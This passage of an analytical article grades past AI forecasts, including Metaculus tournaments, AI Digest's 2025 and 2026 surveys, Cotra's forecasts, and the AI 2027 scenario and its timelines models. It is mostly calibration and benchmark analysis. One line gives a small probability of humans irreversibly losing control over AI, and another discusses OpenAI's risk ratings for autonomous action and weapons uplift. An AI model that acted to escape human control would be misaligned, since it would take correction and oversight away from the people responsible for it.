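| Metaculus's weighted forecast | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| No-information baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The community's skill score against the baseline is 0.17 on yes-or-no questions and 0.44 on numerical ones. The weighted forecast gives more influence to people with good records and pushes the result away from 50%, which helped on the yes-or-no questions. It did slightly worse on the numerical ones, where the community's worst forecasts were already overconfident.

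Metaculus argued that a score of 0.207 is respectable because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score worse on questions whose true probability lies between 30% and 70%. In its simulations, a perfectly calibrated community would have scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time. The claim that the forecasts were "near chance" was therefore wrong. Still, chance is an easy baseline to beat, since it represents someone who knows nothing, and the site's forecasts on other subjects are considerably more accurate.

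Despite the prize money, forecasts in the Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy analysed had an average logarithmic score of only 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site and zero for a flat forecast. About 30% of the forecasts did worse than a flat one. Top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts had averaged 1.77 on an earlier, smaller set of AI questions. The questions differed, so this doesn't prove that the selected group was better, but it suggests that choosing forecasters carefully may matter more than paying them.

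In the paid tournament, forecasts were no more accurate on questions with more forecasters, perhaps because every question had at least 25. Forecasts made about two years ahead scored roughly as well as those made less than a year ahead. However, most of these questions resolved before GPT-4 was released or very soon after, and many concerned supercomputers, share prices or counts of papers, so these results give little reason to expect the same for forecasts of what models can do.

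## Forecasts one year ahead, 2025 and 2026

Hypermind's forecasters missed the June 2022 MATH score by 37.6 points, so forecasts made less than a year ahead can still be inaccurate. By late 2024, forecasters had several more years of benchmark scores and could learn from that miss. AI Digest's survey for 2025 gives a good indication of how much they had learned.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

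The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and asked what the state of AI would be at the end of 2025. AI Digest recruited most of the 421 respondents through the social network X and its own newsletter, so the sample was far from random. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, whereas the corresponding year in the 2023 AI Impacts survey was 2047. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

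About half of the survey concerned benchmarks related to AI research:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

These forecasts were much better than Hypermind's first attempt. Two were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best score it knew of was 66.3%, but a later correction of that score to 72.6% doubled the forecast's error. On the four tests scored in percentages, the median forecast was about 7 points too low on average.

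### Before and after o3

OpenAI announced its o3 model about three weeks after the survey opened. According to figures in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the ranked participants made their forecasts before the announcement and 275 after it.

AI Digest points out in *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) that o3's FrontierMath score of about 24% already exceeded the early respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts the early median about 30 points below the final result and the later median about 10 points above it, which implies forecasts of roughly 11% and 51%. The combined median of 40% was so accurate partly by luck, because it mixed forecasts that were too low with others that were too high. If everyone had answered before o3 was announced, the miss would have been nearly as large as Hypermind's.

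The later respondents were right to raise their forecasts, but they raised them too far. Epoch AI's reviewer also forecast too high in May 2025, when he expected a score clearly above 50% and thought 75% was reasonable. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level, so a model that could solve most of the first two groups would score close to 75%. But these levels did not separate the problems that models could solve from the ones they couldn't, partly because models could sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

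### Why Cybench and SWE-bench Verified missed

A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts. Some said the tasks looked hard, and they did not extrapolate from earlier scores. Others thought laboratories would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking invites scrutiny. Anthropic did publish a high score, reporting that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 32 of the 39 tasks it ran.

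The organisers also gave respondents an outdated record of 35% as the starting score, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If respondents had added the same 27-point gain to 45%, they would have forecast 72%, and their error would have been half as large.

Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, and *AI 2027* did too, with a forecast of 85% by mid-2025. The respondents argued that reasoning models suited the tasks, that laboratories worked hard to score well on the test, and that benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores start to rise. Epoch AI considers all three arguments broadly right and is puzzled that scores didn't end up closer to 90%. Faulty problems probably don't explain the gap, since they make up perhaps 5% to 10% of the test, and the many models Epoch AI has run have together solved 87% of the problems.

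The starting score may explain part of this miss too. OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3, and some respondents took that as the record. AI Digest later ruled the figure out because it came from the best of five attempts at each problem, which left a record of 62%. Someone who expected a gain of 16 points would forecast 88% starting from 71.7%, but 78% starting from 62%, which is much closer to the result. But other respondents started from 55%, the figure in the original survey, which should have made their forecasts too low.

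Forecasters disagreed about what kind of test OSWorld was. Those who predicted high scores saw it as a set of engineering problems that enough effort would solve, while those who predicted low scores thought it depended on understanding images, which language models were weak at then. Epoch AI notes that a model can do much of the test without looking at the screen, which few people probably knew.

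### How wide were the ranges?

Respondents could add an 80% range to each forecast, and between 111 and 149 people did so on each question. The ranges contained the result 87% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, 86% on OSWorld, 77% on FrontierMath and 70% on Cybench. Including RE-Bench, 557 of 684 ranges (81%) contained the result, almost exactly the share expected from a calibrated group. But that figure is based on only five outcomes. Most respondents also gave no ranges, and those who did may have thought harder about what they didn't know.

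Nicholas Carlini, who studies machine learning security, set up a longer test in *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024) because he suspected that people are badly overconfident. He often meets people with firm opinions about AI's future, and thinks they would have been just as confident five years earlier, and completely wrong. His impression comes from conversations, but his questionnaire can test it. Of its about 30 questions, half ask for a probability and half for a range that the respondent is 90% sure will contain the answer. Carlini planned to email participants every January from 2026 to 2030 to show them how their forecasts were doing.

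A calibrated person should expect one or two misses on 15 such ranges and, if the outcomes were independent, would miss five or more only about one time in 80. The test can therefore identify a seriously overconfident person, who could go unnoticed in AI Digest's pooled figures if the other respondents were more careful.

### Short and long timelines

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The first group averaged −0.014 and the second 0.059 on a leaderboard with scores from about −6 to 2, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.39).

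Someone who thinks benchmarks measure little of what matters can expect fast progress on benchmarks but slow progress towards human-level AI. Epoch AI describes views on what benchmarks measure as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-writer of *AI 2027* who then expected general AI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that it is decades away.

Respondents were about right on benchmarks, but this is little evidence that their median date of 2030 is on track too, a conclusion AI Futures Project remarks one might naively draw. People with later dates did just as well, so accuracy on next year's benchmarks doesn't show which group is right about the longer run.

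The project's own staff did well. Jonas Vollmer finished 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. They gained most from their forecasts of Cybench scores and public concern about AI. Vollmer lost most by forecasting too high a score on SWE-bench Verified, and the other two by forecasting too high a score on RE-Bench. Lifland kept his entry anonymous because he chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved.

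### Risk levels, revenue and public concern

The other half of the survey moved away from benchmarks. Four questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger its models pose, before any safeguards, in four areas:

| Risk area | Change asked about | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Acting autonomously | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
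| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | No answer | – |

The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%. Most of the penalty comes from the weapons question. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reached the high level if it could either help an expert develop a novel threat or give someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known one. Many respondents argued that novel threats would be too hard, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But these respondents paid too little attention to the second condition, which GPT-5.2 seems to have met.

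These forecasts also depended on how a company would classify its own products. When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, AI Digest expected to declare the weapons question ambiguous because the new version tracked biological and chemical risks differently, but it eventually resolved the question as yes. Because there were only three answers, that decision determines whether the group looks good or bad. Without the weapons question, the average score would have been 0.14.

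Respondents were furthest off on revenue. They forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of respondents' 80% confidence intervals contained it.

Some respondents may have forecast the year's total revenue, which is lower than annualised revenue when revenue is growing, but of the 33 who explained their answers, only two clearly did so, while nine clearly meant annualised revenue. The starting figure was a larger problem. The survey gave $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI number from August 2024, but the true figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's starting figure. Applying that growth to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, so the old number explains roughly 40% of the miss.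 The rest came from revenue growing 4.8-fold in a year instead of 3.4-fold.

By contrast, the respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup polls, but the share rose only from around 0.4% in late 2024 to about 0.6%. Those who forecast at least 5% often expected job losses and safety worries to draw public attention. Epoch AI suspects that many others picked a small round number.

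### The survey for 2026

AI Digest and AI Futures Project ran the survey again for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. Its questions resolve on 31 December, but traders on Manifold have bet on several of them, and two of those are already nearly settled.

In Manifold's market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, the organisers fit a line to all the record-setting models of the previous twelve months whenever a model sets a record, which makes the result less dependent on one noisy measurement. Lifland has the final say. In early 2026 the market's median was between 3.5 and 4 months, and METR's estimate in November was about 3.6. One trader noticed that METR's new tasks had raised the horizons of models from late 2025, so growth during 2026 would look slower than under the old figures.

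In March, traders in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* gave 170 to 175 a 29% chance, the highest of any range. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November. If the index's new statistical method has changed what the scores mean, the rules allow the organisers to adjust them or call the question ambiguous.

In Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*, traders gave an 86% chance that YouGov's last poll of the year would show more Americans believing that AI's drawbacks outweigh its benefits than the reverse.

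### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts

Cotra, the METR researcher, came third in the 2025 survey. She registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, a week before o3 was announced. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that her forecasts were too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath and far too low on revenue, which she put at about $17 billion. She says the usual view is the reverse, that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate AI's usefulness. She had also misread the revenue question as asking for the year's total, which did come to about $17 billion. She doesn't count this as a success, because she got her number by multiplying the survey's starting figure.

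#### Time horizons and the index

On 14 January 2026 she published forecasts for the end of that year. Her median for METR's longest 50% time horizon was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of around 40. The record at the time was 4 hours and 49 minutes. Continuing the trend since 2019, a little under two doublings a year, would give somewhat less than 20 hours, and she added a few hours because recent progress might have been faster.

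By 5 March Cotra thought this forecast was much too low, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon and partly because AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler. Those jobs were precisely specified and would take a person weeks or months. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by December, if METR could find a way to measure it.

METR's November result, a time horizon of about a working week, falls between her two forecasts. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon had doubled 3.1 times since January, compared with the 2.3 doublings she had forecast for the whole year. The pace ratio is 1.3, and the result was at her 80th percentile. Her March guess, by contrast, looks too high. At a doubling every 3.6 months, a 40-hour horizon in late November would grow to only about 52 hours by the end of the year. The comparison is rough, but she seems to have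 overreacted to one striking model, as the survey's respondents did after o3.

Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index was also somewhat low. She expected it to rise from 154 to 169, and it had reached 174 by November, again a pace ratio of 1.3. Her other median forecasts can't be checked until the end of the year. They include combined annualised revenue of $110 billion for the same three companies (20th to 80th percentile $60 billion to $300 billion) and 2% of Americans naming technology as the top problem.

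#### Ten milestones

Cotra also listed ten tasks, five that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026 and five that she gave about 20%. Planned Obsolescence (2026) published her check of them as of 13 August:

| Category | About 80% likely | Status | About 20% likely | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
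| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a longer film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Game design | Make a basic two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an original game as good as two she admires | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 IMO | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

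AI progress in mathematics was well ahead of her forecast. In July several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a year after all of them had failed on problem 6. The journal-paper milestone is ambiguous because readers objected that AI could find proofs but couldn't explain them well enough to write the paper. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs that followed in the autumn leave little doubt about AI's mathematical ability, but it is still unclear whether the writing should count.

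Logistics and video were roughly on track. The birthday party was hard to judge, even though it is an ordinary task. AI seemed able to do each part of it, but Cotra could find no documented case of an AI doing the whole job. She used two AI models to help with the grading. Anthropic's Fable gave the assessment that somebody had probably done it without publicising it, while OpenAI's Sol gave the assessment that probably nobody had. Cotra leaned towards Sol's.

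In June, Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. In the card game Slay the Spire 2, agents using software built specially for the game won six of ten runs on the easiest setting and none of 21 runs two difficulty levels higher.

If the year had ended in August with three of the likelier tasks done and none of the harder ones, her Brier score would have been 0.16, the expected score for perfectly calibrated forecasts of 80% and 20%. Counting the mathematics paper as done would have raised it to 0.22. With the paper counted, the score will fall to 0.10 if the party and video tasks are also done by December.

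Cotra estimates that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, which agrees with the pace ratios for her numerical forecasts. She cautions that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks suit AI. She also thinks the two video tasks she set were too close in difficulty. In January, several people whose views she respects had told her the whole list was probably too optimistic.

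Her remaining forecasts were for extreme events in 2026. She gave a 10% chance that a leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter, a 5% chance that AI would outperform the top human expert in every field, and a 0.5% chance that humans would irreversibly lose control over AI. If none of these happens, she will score very well on them, as will anyone who thought them impossible.

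### The fast progress that came late

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought at the start of 2025 that a burst of very fast progress was plausible. Laboratories were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and starting much larger training runs. He thought that if both had gone well, models might have reached an eight-hour time horizon, come near the ceiling on SWE-bench Verified and scored 75% to 80% on Cybench by August.

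GPT-5's horizon that month was only a little over two hours. Greenblatt thought that even the speed-up he saw in 2025 might reflect a single jump with o3. He expected a doubling about every 170 days for the next two years, and a two-week horizon around the start of 2028. He also cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. One reader asked whether he was reading too much into a single model, and suggested that OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible.

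The reader was at least partly right. If the time horizon had doubled every 170 days from GPT-5's original measurement, it would have reached about 15 hours by late November 2026, or 24 hours starting from METR's revised figure. The measured horizon was about 40 hours, so it doubled 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast as forecast.

Greenblatt changed his mind well before then. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he explains that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had exceeded his expectations, which could have been ordinary variation, but that Opus 4.6 then did too. He raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 to about 26%, almost exactly its level at the start of 2025. He also now expected progress to be faster in 2026 than in 2025, having previously expected it to be slower.

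He traced part of his error to underestimating AI agents on large software projects that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. He had expected the 50% time horizon on these projects to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but came to think it was about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100 times. An agent can write its own tests for such a project and keep fixing whatever fails, so its mistakes seldom ruin the result. In his trials, agents did the equivalent of 3 to 12 months of useful work on these projects. On a research problem that depended more on choosing good ideas, they did the equivalent of between a few days and a little over a week.

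The choice of task affects how a year-ahead forecast scores, since the same models could support a claim of a time horizon of months or of days. Greenblatt's new forecast for the end of 2026 was a horizon of years to decades on easily checked projects at 50% success, but only hours or days at 90%.

### The State of AI Report

Of the ten predictions that the State of AI Report made in 2025, two were hits, five were partial hits and three were misses. The hit rate of 20% was well below the report's overall rate of 48%. One hit was the prediction that a Chinese lab would take first place on a major leaderboard, which Moonshot did in July 2026 when its Kimi K3 model topped a web development ranking.

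The predictions have been more accurate about technology and companies than about deals and governments. Among the 59 made from 2018 to 2024, counting partial hits as half, the success rate was 75% for industry, 63% for research, 44% for hardware, and 38% for both investment and geopolitics, though investment and geopolitics had only four predictions each. Many of the misses were too early. For example, access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies was predicted in 2018 to become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, but that took until about 2022.

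State of AI Report grades its own forecasts in *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), and some of the verdicts are generous. A 2021 forecast said a new kind of image-recognition model would match the record with a tenth of the parameters. The authors counted it as a hit because a model with about a fifth of the parameters "almost matched" the record. Another said AI agents would surpass human performance in large game environments, and they counted it as a hit because two systems had made progress in that direction. Counting both as misses would lower the hit rate from 48% to 45%.

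They argue that a coin flip is the wrong standard for their record, because most of the predictions are about unlikely events. Outside forecasts are available for one year. In Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020), the median forecast among 31 forecasters was four out of eight, and the authors later judged five to be true. The forecasters therefore gave the average prediction that year about a 50% chance. Several of the correct predictions over the years were also that something would *not* happen, for example that Nvidia would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm, or that no company's self-driving cars would cover more than 15 million miles in 2019.

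The authors say they write every prediction so that readers can check it within about a year. One of the nine predictions for 2027 is just "AGI 2027", so they will have to decide what it means before they can grade it.

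## Timeline models and scenarios

A timeline model estimates when AI will reach a milestone, such as being able to do all of an AI researcher's work. No single trend line gives that date, so the model combines several estimates, such as how much computing power the milestone requires and how quickly computing gets cheaper. A scenario presents a similar chain of estimates as a dated story. One bad estimate can move the final date by years, but readers can check many of the estimates long before the milestone arrives.

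### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra built the best-known early timeline model in 2020, while working at Open Philanthropy. She wanted to estimate when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. The model has five steps:

1. Use biology to estimate how much computing power the training would take with the methods of 2020.
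2. Estimate how quickly better algorithms reduce that requirement.
3. Estimate how quickly the price of computing falls.
4. Estimate how much a developer would spend on one training run in each future year.
5. For each year, calculate the chance that the affordable computing power exceeds the requirement.

Cotra's central guess was that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. A person has lived for about 10⁹ seconds by their early thirties, so learning what an adult knows would take about 10²⁴ operations. This was the lowest of her six "anchors". The highest, about 10⁴¹, was her estimate of the computation that animals' nervous systems performed throughout evolution. She gave each anchor a weight and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low. The resulting median date was about 2050.

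The anchors span 17 powers of ten, so the forecast date depends heavily on their weights, which are hard to check. Taken literally, the lowest anchor already looks too low. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train its largest Llama 3 model, nearly 40 times that anchor, and the model's impact was nowhere near that of the Industrial Revolution. But Cotra gave this anchor only 5% of the weight.

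Cotra's other inputs are easier to check. A reader of AI Futures Project's scorecard for *AI 2027* quotes a retrospective by Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's writers. Alexander thinks Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing, so she more or less predicted the recent boom in data-centre construction. He says she ignored changes in the length of training runs and badly underestimated algorithmic progress, assuming about 30% a year when the actual rate was about 200%.

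An error like this compounds quickly. Over five years, algorithmic progress of 30% a year cuts the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 3.7, while progress of 200% a year (a tripling) cuts it by a factor of 243. Suppose the computing power required in 2020 was a million times what anyone could afford, and that lower prices and bigger budgets doubled the affordable amount every year. The gap would close in about 14 years at the slower rate of progress and about 8 at the faster one.

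Alexander traces the mistake to a single study that Cotra relied on. It measured how much less computing power developers needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and progress on that task turned out to be a poor guide to progress in language models.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She thought AI able to automate AI research might be enough to transform the world, and that it might need less training on long tasks than she had assumed. None of her changes simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. It is too early to judge either median, but the inputs that can be checked suggest the model's dates were too late.

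### What 2026 Looks Like

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, published a year-by-year story called *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. These are some of its more checkable claims:

| Year | Claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Chatbots are fun but shallow, and people pay for them | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and began charging for a better version in early 2023 | Right, within months |
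| 2023 | The largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars and take a year to train | GPT-4 cost over $100 million and took a few months | Right on cost, wrong on time |
| 2024 | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Llama 3 used 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Close |
| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Meta's Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022 | Probably too late |
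| 2026 | AI assistants that act on a user's behalf become common | Programmers adopted AI agents widely in 2025 and 2026 | About right |
| 2026 | Rival propaganda systems have divided the internet between them | AI propaganda has been less effective than Kokotajlo feared | Wrong so far |

Kokotajlo's forecast for training compute was the most impressive. It implied 7.3 doublings from GPT-3, and compute had doubled 6.9 times by the time of Llama 3, a pace ratio of 0.95. OpenAI's 2018 trend line implied 14.7 doublings over the same period.

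Kokotajlo attached no probabilities to these claims, and some are vague enough that a lenient grader could mark them correct. Still, a forecaster who assumed "no change" in 2021 would have missed nearly everything in the table. Kokotajlo considers *AI 2027* the more speculative of his two scenarios. The earlier one mostly extended existing trends and followed their effects on society, but *AI 2027* also describes what happens after AI begins to speed up its own development.

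### Situational Awareness

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that made the idea of human-level AI by 2027 much better known. He estimated that training compute was growing by about half a power of ten (a factor of 3.2) each year, and that better algorithms added the same amount. His estimate for algorithms was close to the rate of progress that Cotra's model had lacked. He expected further gains from "unhobbling", his word for giving models tools, memory and time to think.

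His near-term predictions held up well. He expected models to match human experts within a generation or two on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions. The best model at the time scored about 60%, and he put experts at about 80%. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% three months later, and o3 scored 88% in December 2024. He also expected the largest computing cluster of 2026 to draw about a gigawatt of power, and by late 2025 several companies had sites of that size due to open in 2026.

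He was slightly too optimistic about OpenAI's revenue, which had been doubling every six months. He expected it to reach an annual rate of $10 billion by late 2024 or early 2025, and it reached that rate around June 2025.

His most quoted claims are harder to grade. He wrote that machines would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. They have in olympiad mathematics, but may not have in running an office. He also called it "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. That date has not passed, and the phrase could mean 20% or 70%, so we won't be able to calculate a Brier score even if the outcome is clear.

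### How AI 2027 measures its own pace

*AI 2027* appeared on 3 April 2025 and contains more numbers than either of these works. Its story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates programming, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. AI Futures Project, the group behind it, uses the scenario as a measuring instrument:

1. Write a detailed, dated path for how AI will develop.
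2. Wait, then check whether events are roughly following it.
3. If they are, estimate how fast they are moving relative to the scenario.
4. Speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast by the same factor.

For SWE-bench Verified, the scenario started from 72% and forecast 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%:

Pace ratio = (74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 2.5 / 13 ≈ 0.19

Scores had therefore risen at about a fifth of the forecast pace, but this ratio is very sensitive to the starting value. The 72% starting value is close to the o3 score that AI Digest ruled out for its own survey. Without that score, the record was 62%, and starting from there gives a ratio of 12.5/23, or 0.54.

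The scorecard of February 2026 put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but the parts varied widely:

| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Actual | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | 0.19 |
| 80% time horizon, corrected curve | – | – | 1.04 |
| 80% time horizon, curve on the published graph | – | – | 0.66 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
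| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Behind |
| How much AI speeds up AI software research | – | – | 0.17 |

The time horizon has two ratios because the group made a mistake in a graph it shared with the scenario. The line on the graph rose faster than a typical run of the group's timelines model in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027. Progress kept pace with such a run but was a third slower than the graph that most readers saw.

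Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, except possibly in the size of the largest training runs. The group's best guess was that no company had trained a model with substantially more computing power than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but it was very unsure because developers reveal so little about training.

The low figure for research speed-up came mainly from the group's decision to lower its estimate for early 2025. The evidence was also poor. In a randomised trial by METR, programmers took longer when they could use AI tools, while the median estimate among Anthropic's technical staff was that AI doubled their coding speed. One reader of the scorecard pointed out that individual estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from a 30% to a 700% speed-up. He suspected that the true effect was larger than the group believed.

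If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the scenario's advance from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it adjusted this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

#### Predictions without numbers

The scenario also described 2025 in words, and the group judged most of those descriptions to be on pace. As predicted, personal assistants struggled to find regular users, while specialised coding agents took off. The scenario's main error here was to put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, whereas the group thinks the gap between leading American companies was at most two months.

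*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, was more favourable than the group's own scorecard. It found that essentially every prediction for August had come true by the end of September. Reaching the five-month mark in six months is about 0.8 times the scenario's pace. The reviewer relied more on events than on benchmark scores, and admitted that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

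#### The 2026 regradings

The group raised its overall figure to about 75% in July 2026, before the August range of 70% to 90%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* dropped several predictions, including some about computing power and the one for SWE-bench Verified, whose ratio of 0.19 had pulled the average down.

The August review found new errors. In the scenario, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together in summer 2026 and puts great effort into acquiring chips, but the group saw no sign of this. OpenBrain also protects itself against well-resourced criminal hackers in the scenario, and the group doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI could do the same. The scenario's largest numerical error was on public concern, where the poll the group had chosen showed no progress toward the forecast level. The scenario was more accurate about the AI gap between China and the United States,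 forecasting six months when a comparison of benchmark scores suggested four.

Revenue is well ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that the scenario projected its leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Counted in doublings from the actual $20 billion at the end of 2025, revenue grew 1.8 times as fast as projected.

The measured time horizon has fallen behind the scenario. The corrected curve reaches an 80% horizon of three working weeks, or 120 hours, at the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours for a model released in April. If that figure doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 17 hours by the end of December, about ten months behind the scenario. An overall ratio near 1 can therefore come from large errors in opposite directions.

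### The dispute over the timelines model

The scenario's dates drew on a separate timelines model, which the blogger titotal criticised at length in June 2025. His main target was an assumption that each doubling of the time horizon might take 10% less time than the one before. Under this assumption, the time taken by all future doublings adds up to a finite number:

Total time = T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ...) = 10 × T

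T is the length of the first doubling. If T is four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting value. Suppose a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten years of work, or about 20,000 hours:

| Starting horizon | Steady four-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 57 months | 31 months |
| 1 minute | 81 months | 35 months |

A starting point sixty times lower delays the coder by two years if every doubling takes the same time, but by only four months if each doubling takes less time than the last. Under the second assumption, the ability of present models has little effect on the forecast. titotal argued that the modellers had too little evidence for an assumption that changes the forecast so much. He also objected that the curve fitted past measurements poorly and that the published graph did not match the model.

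The modellers fixed errors that titotal had found, but at first did not think his criticism would change their overall median much. One of them later added that it plausibly would. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, they deny ever asking people to trust the model completely. titotal had advised readers to choose plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI. The modellers replied that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes with a model are better than vibes alone.

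The model's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Eli Lifland, one of its builders, used 2030 because he suspected it contained mistakes he hadn't found. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 was the better figure. titotal was therefore right that the model was fragile, though a fragile model can still give a roughly correct date.

### Later, then earlier

The AI 2027 scenario was on the fast side of its writers' views from the start. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing. Other members had later dates, and one suggested treating the scenario as the 80th percentile for speed.

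In December 2025 the group replaced the old model with the AI Futures Model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the new model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before fully automating coding.

The next revisions went the other way. They concern the Automated Coder, defined as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming:

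| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists several causes for the April change. METR's new tasks showed a steeper trend, and three newly measured models stayed on it. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

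By August the group had come to distrust time horizons because nobody knew what horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. It preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simple version of this method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would have an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

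The inputs are very uncertain. METR had measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which it thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April had given an average of 4. If the present uplift were 1.2, the same calculation would give a date about a year later.

Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that three methods, based on uplift, revenue and time horizons, gave nearly the same date. But he had guessed the parameters for all three, and the group acknowledged that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing beliefs.

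Lifland was also much less certain than Kokotajlo. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives their 80% ranges in August as June 2027 to October 2070 for Lifland and January 2027 to April 2030 for Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's range is narrow enough that his forecast will be tested soon, while almost any outcome would fall inside Lifland's.
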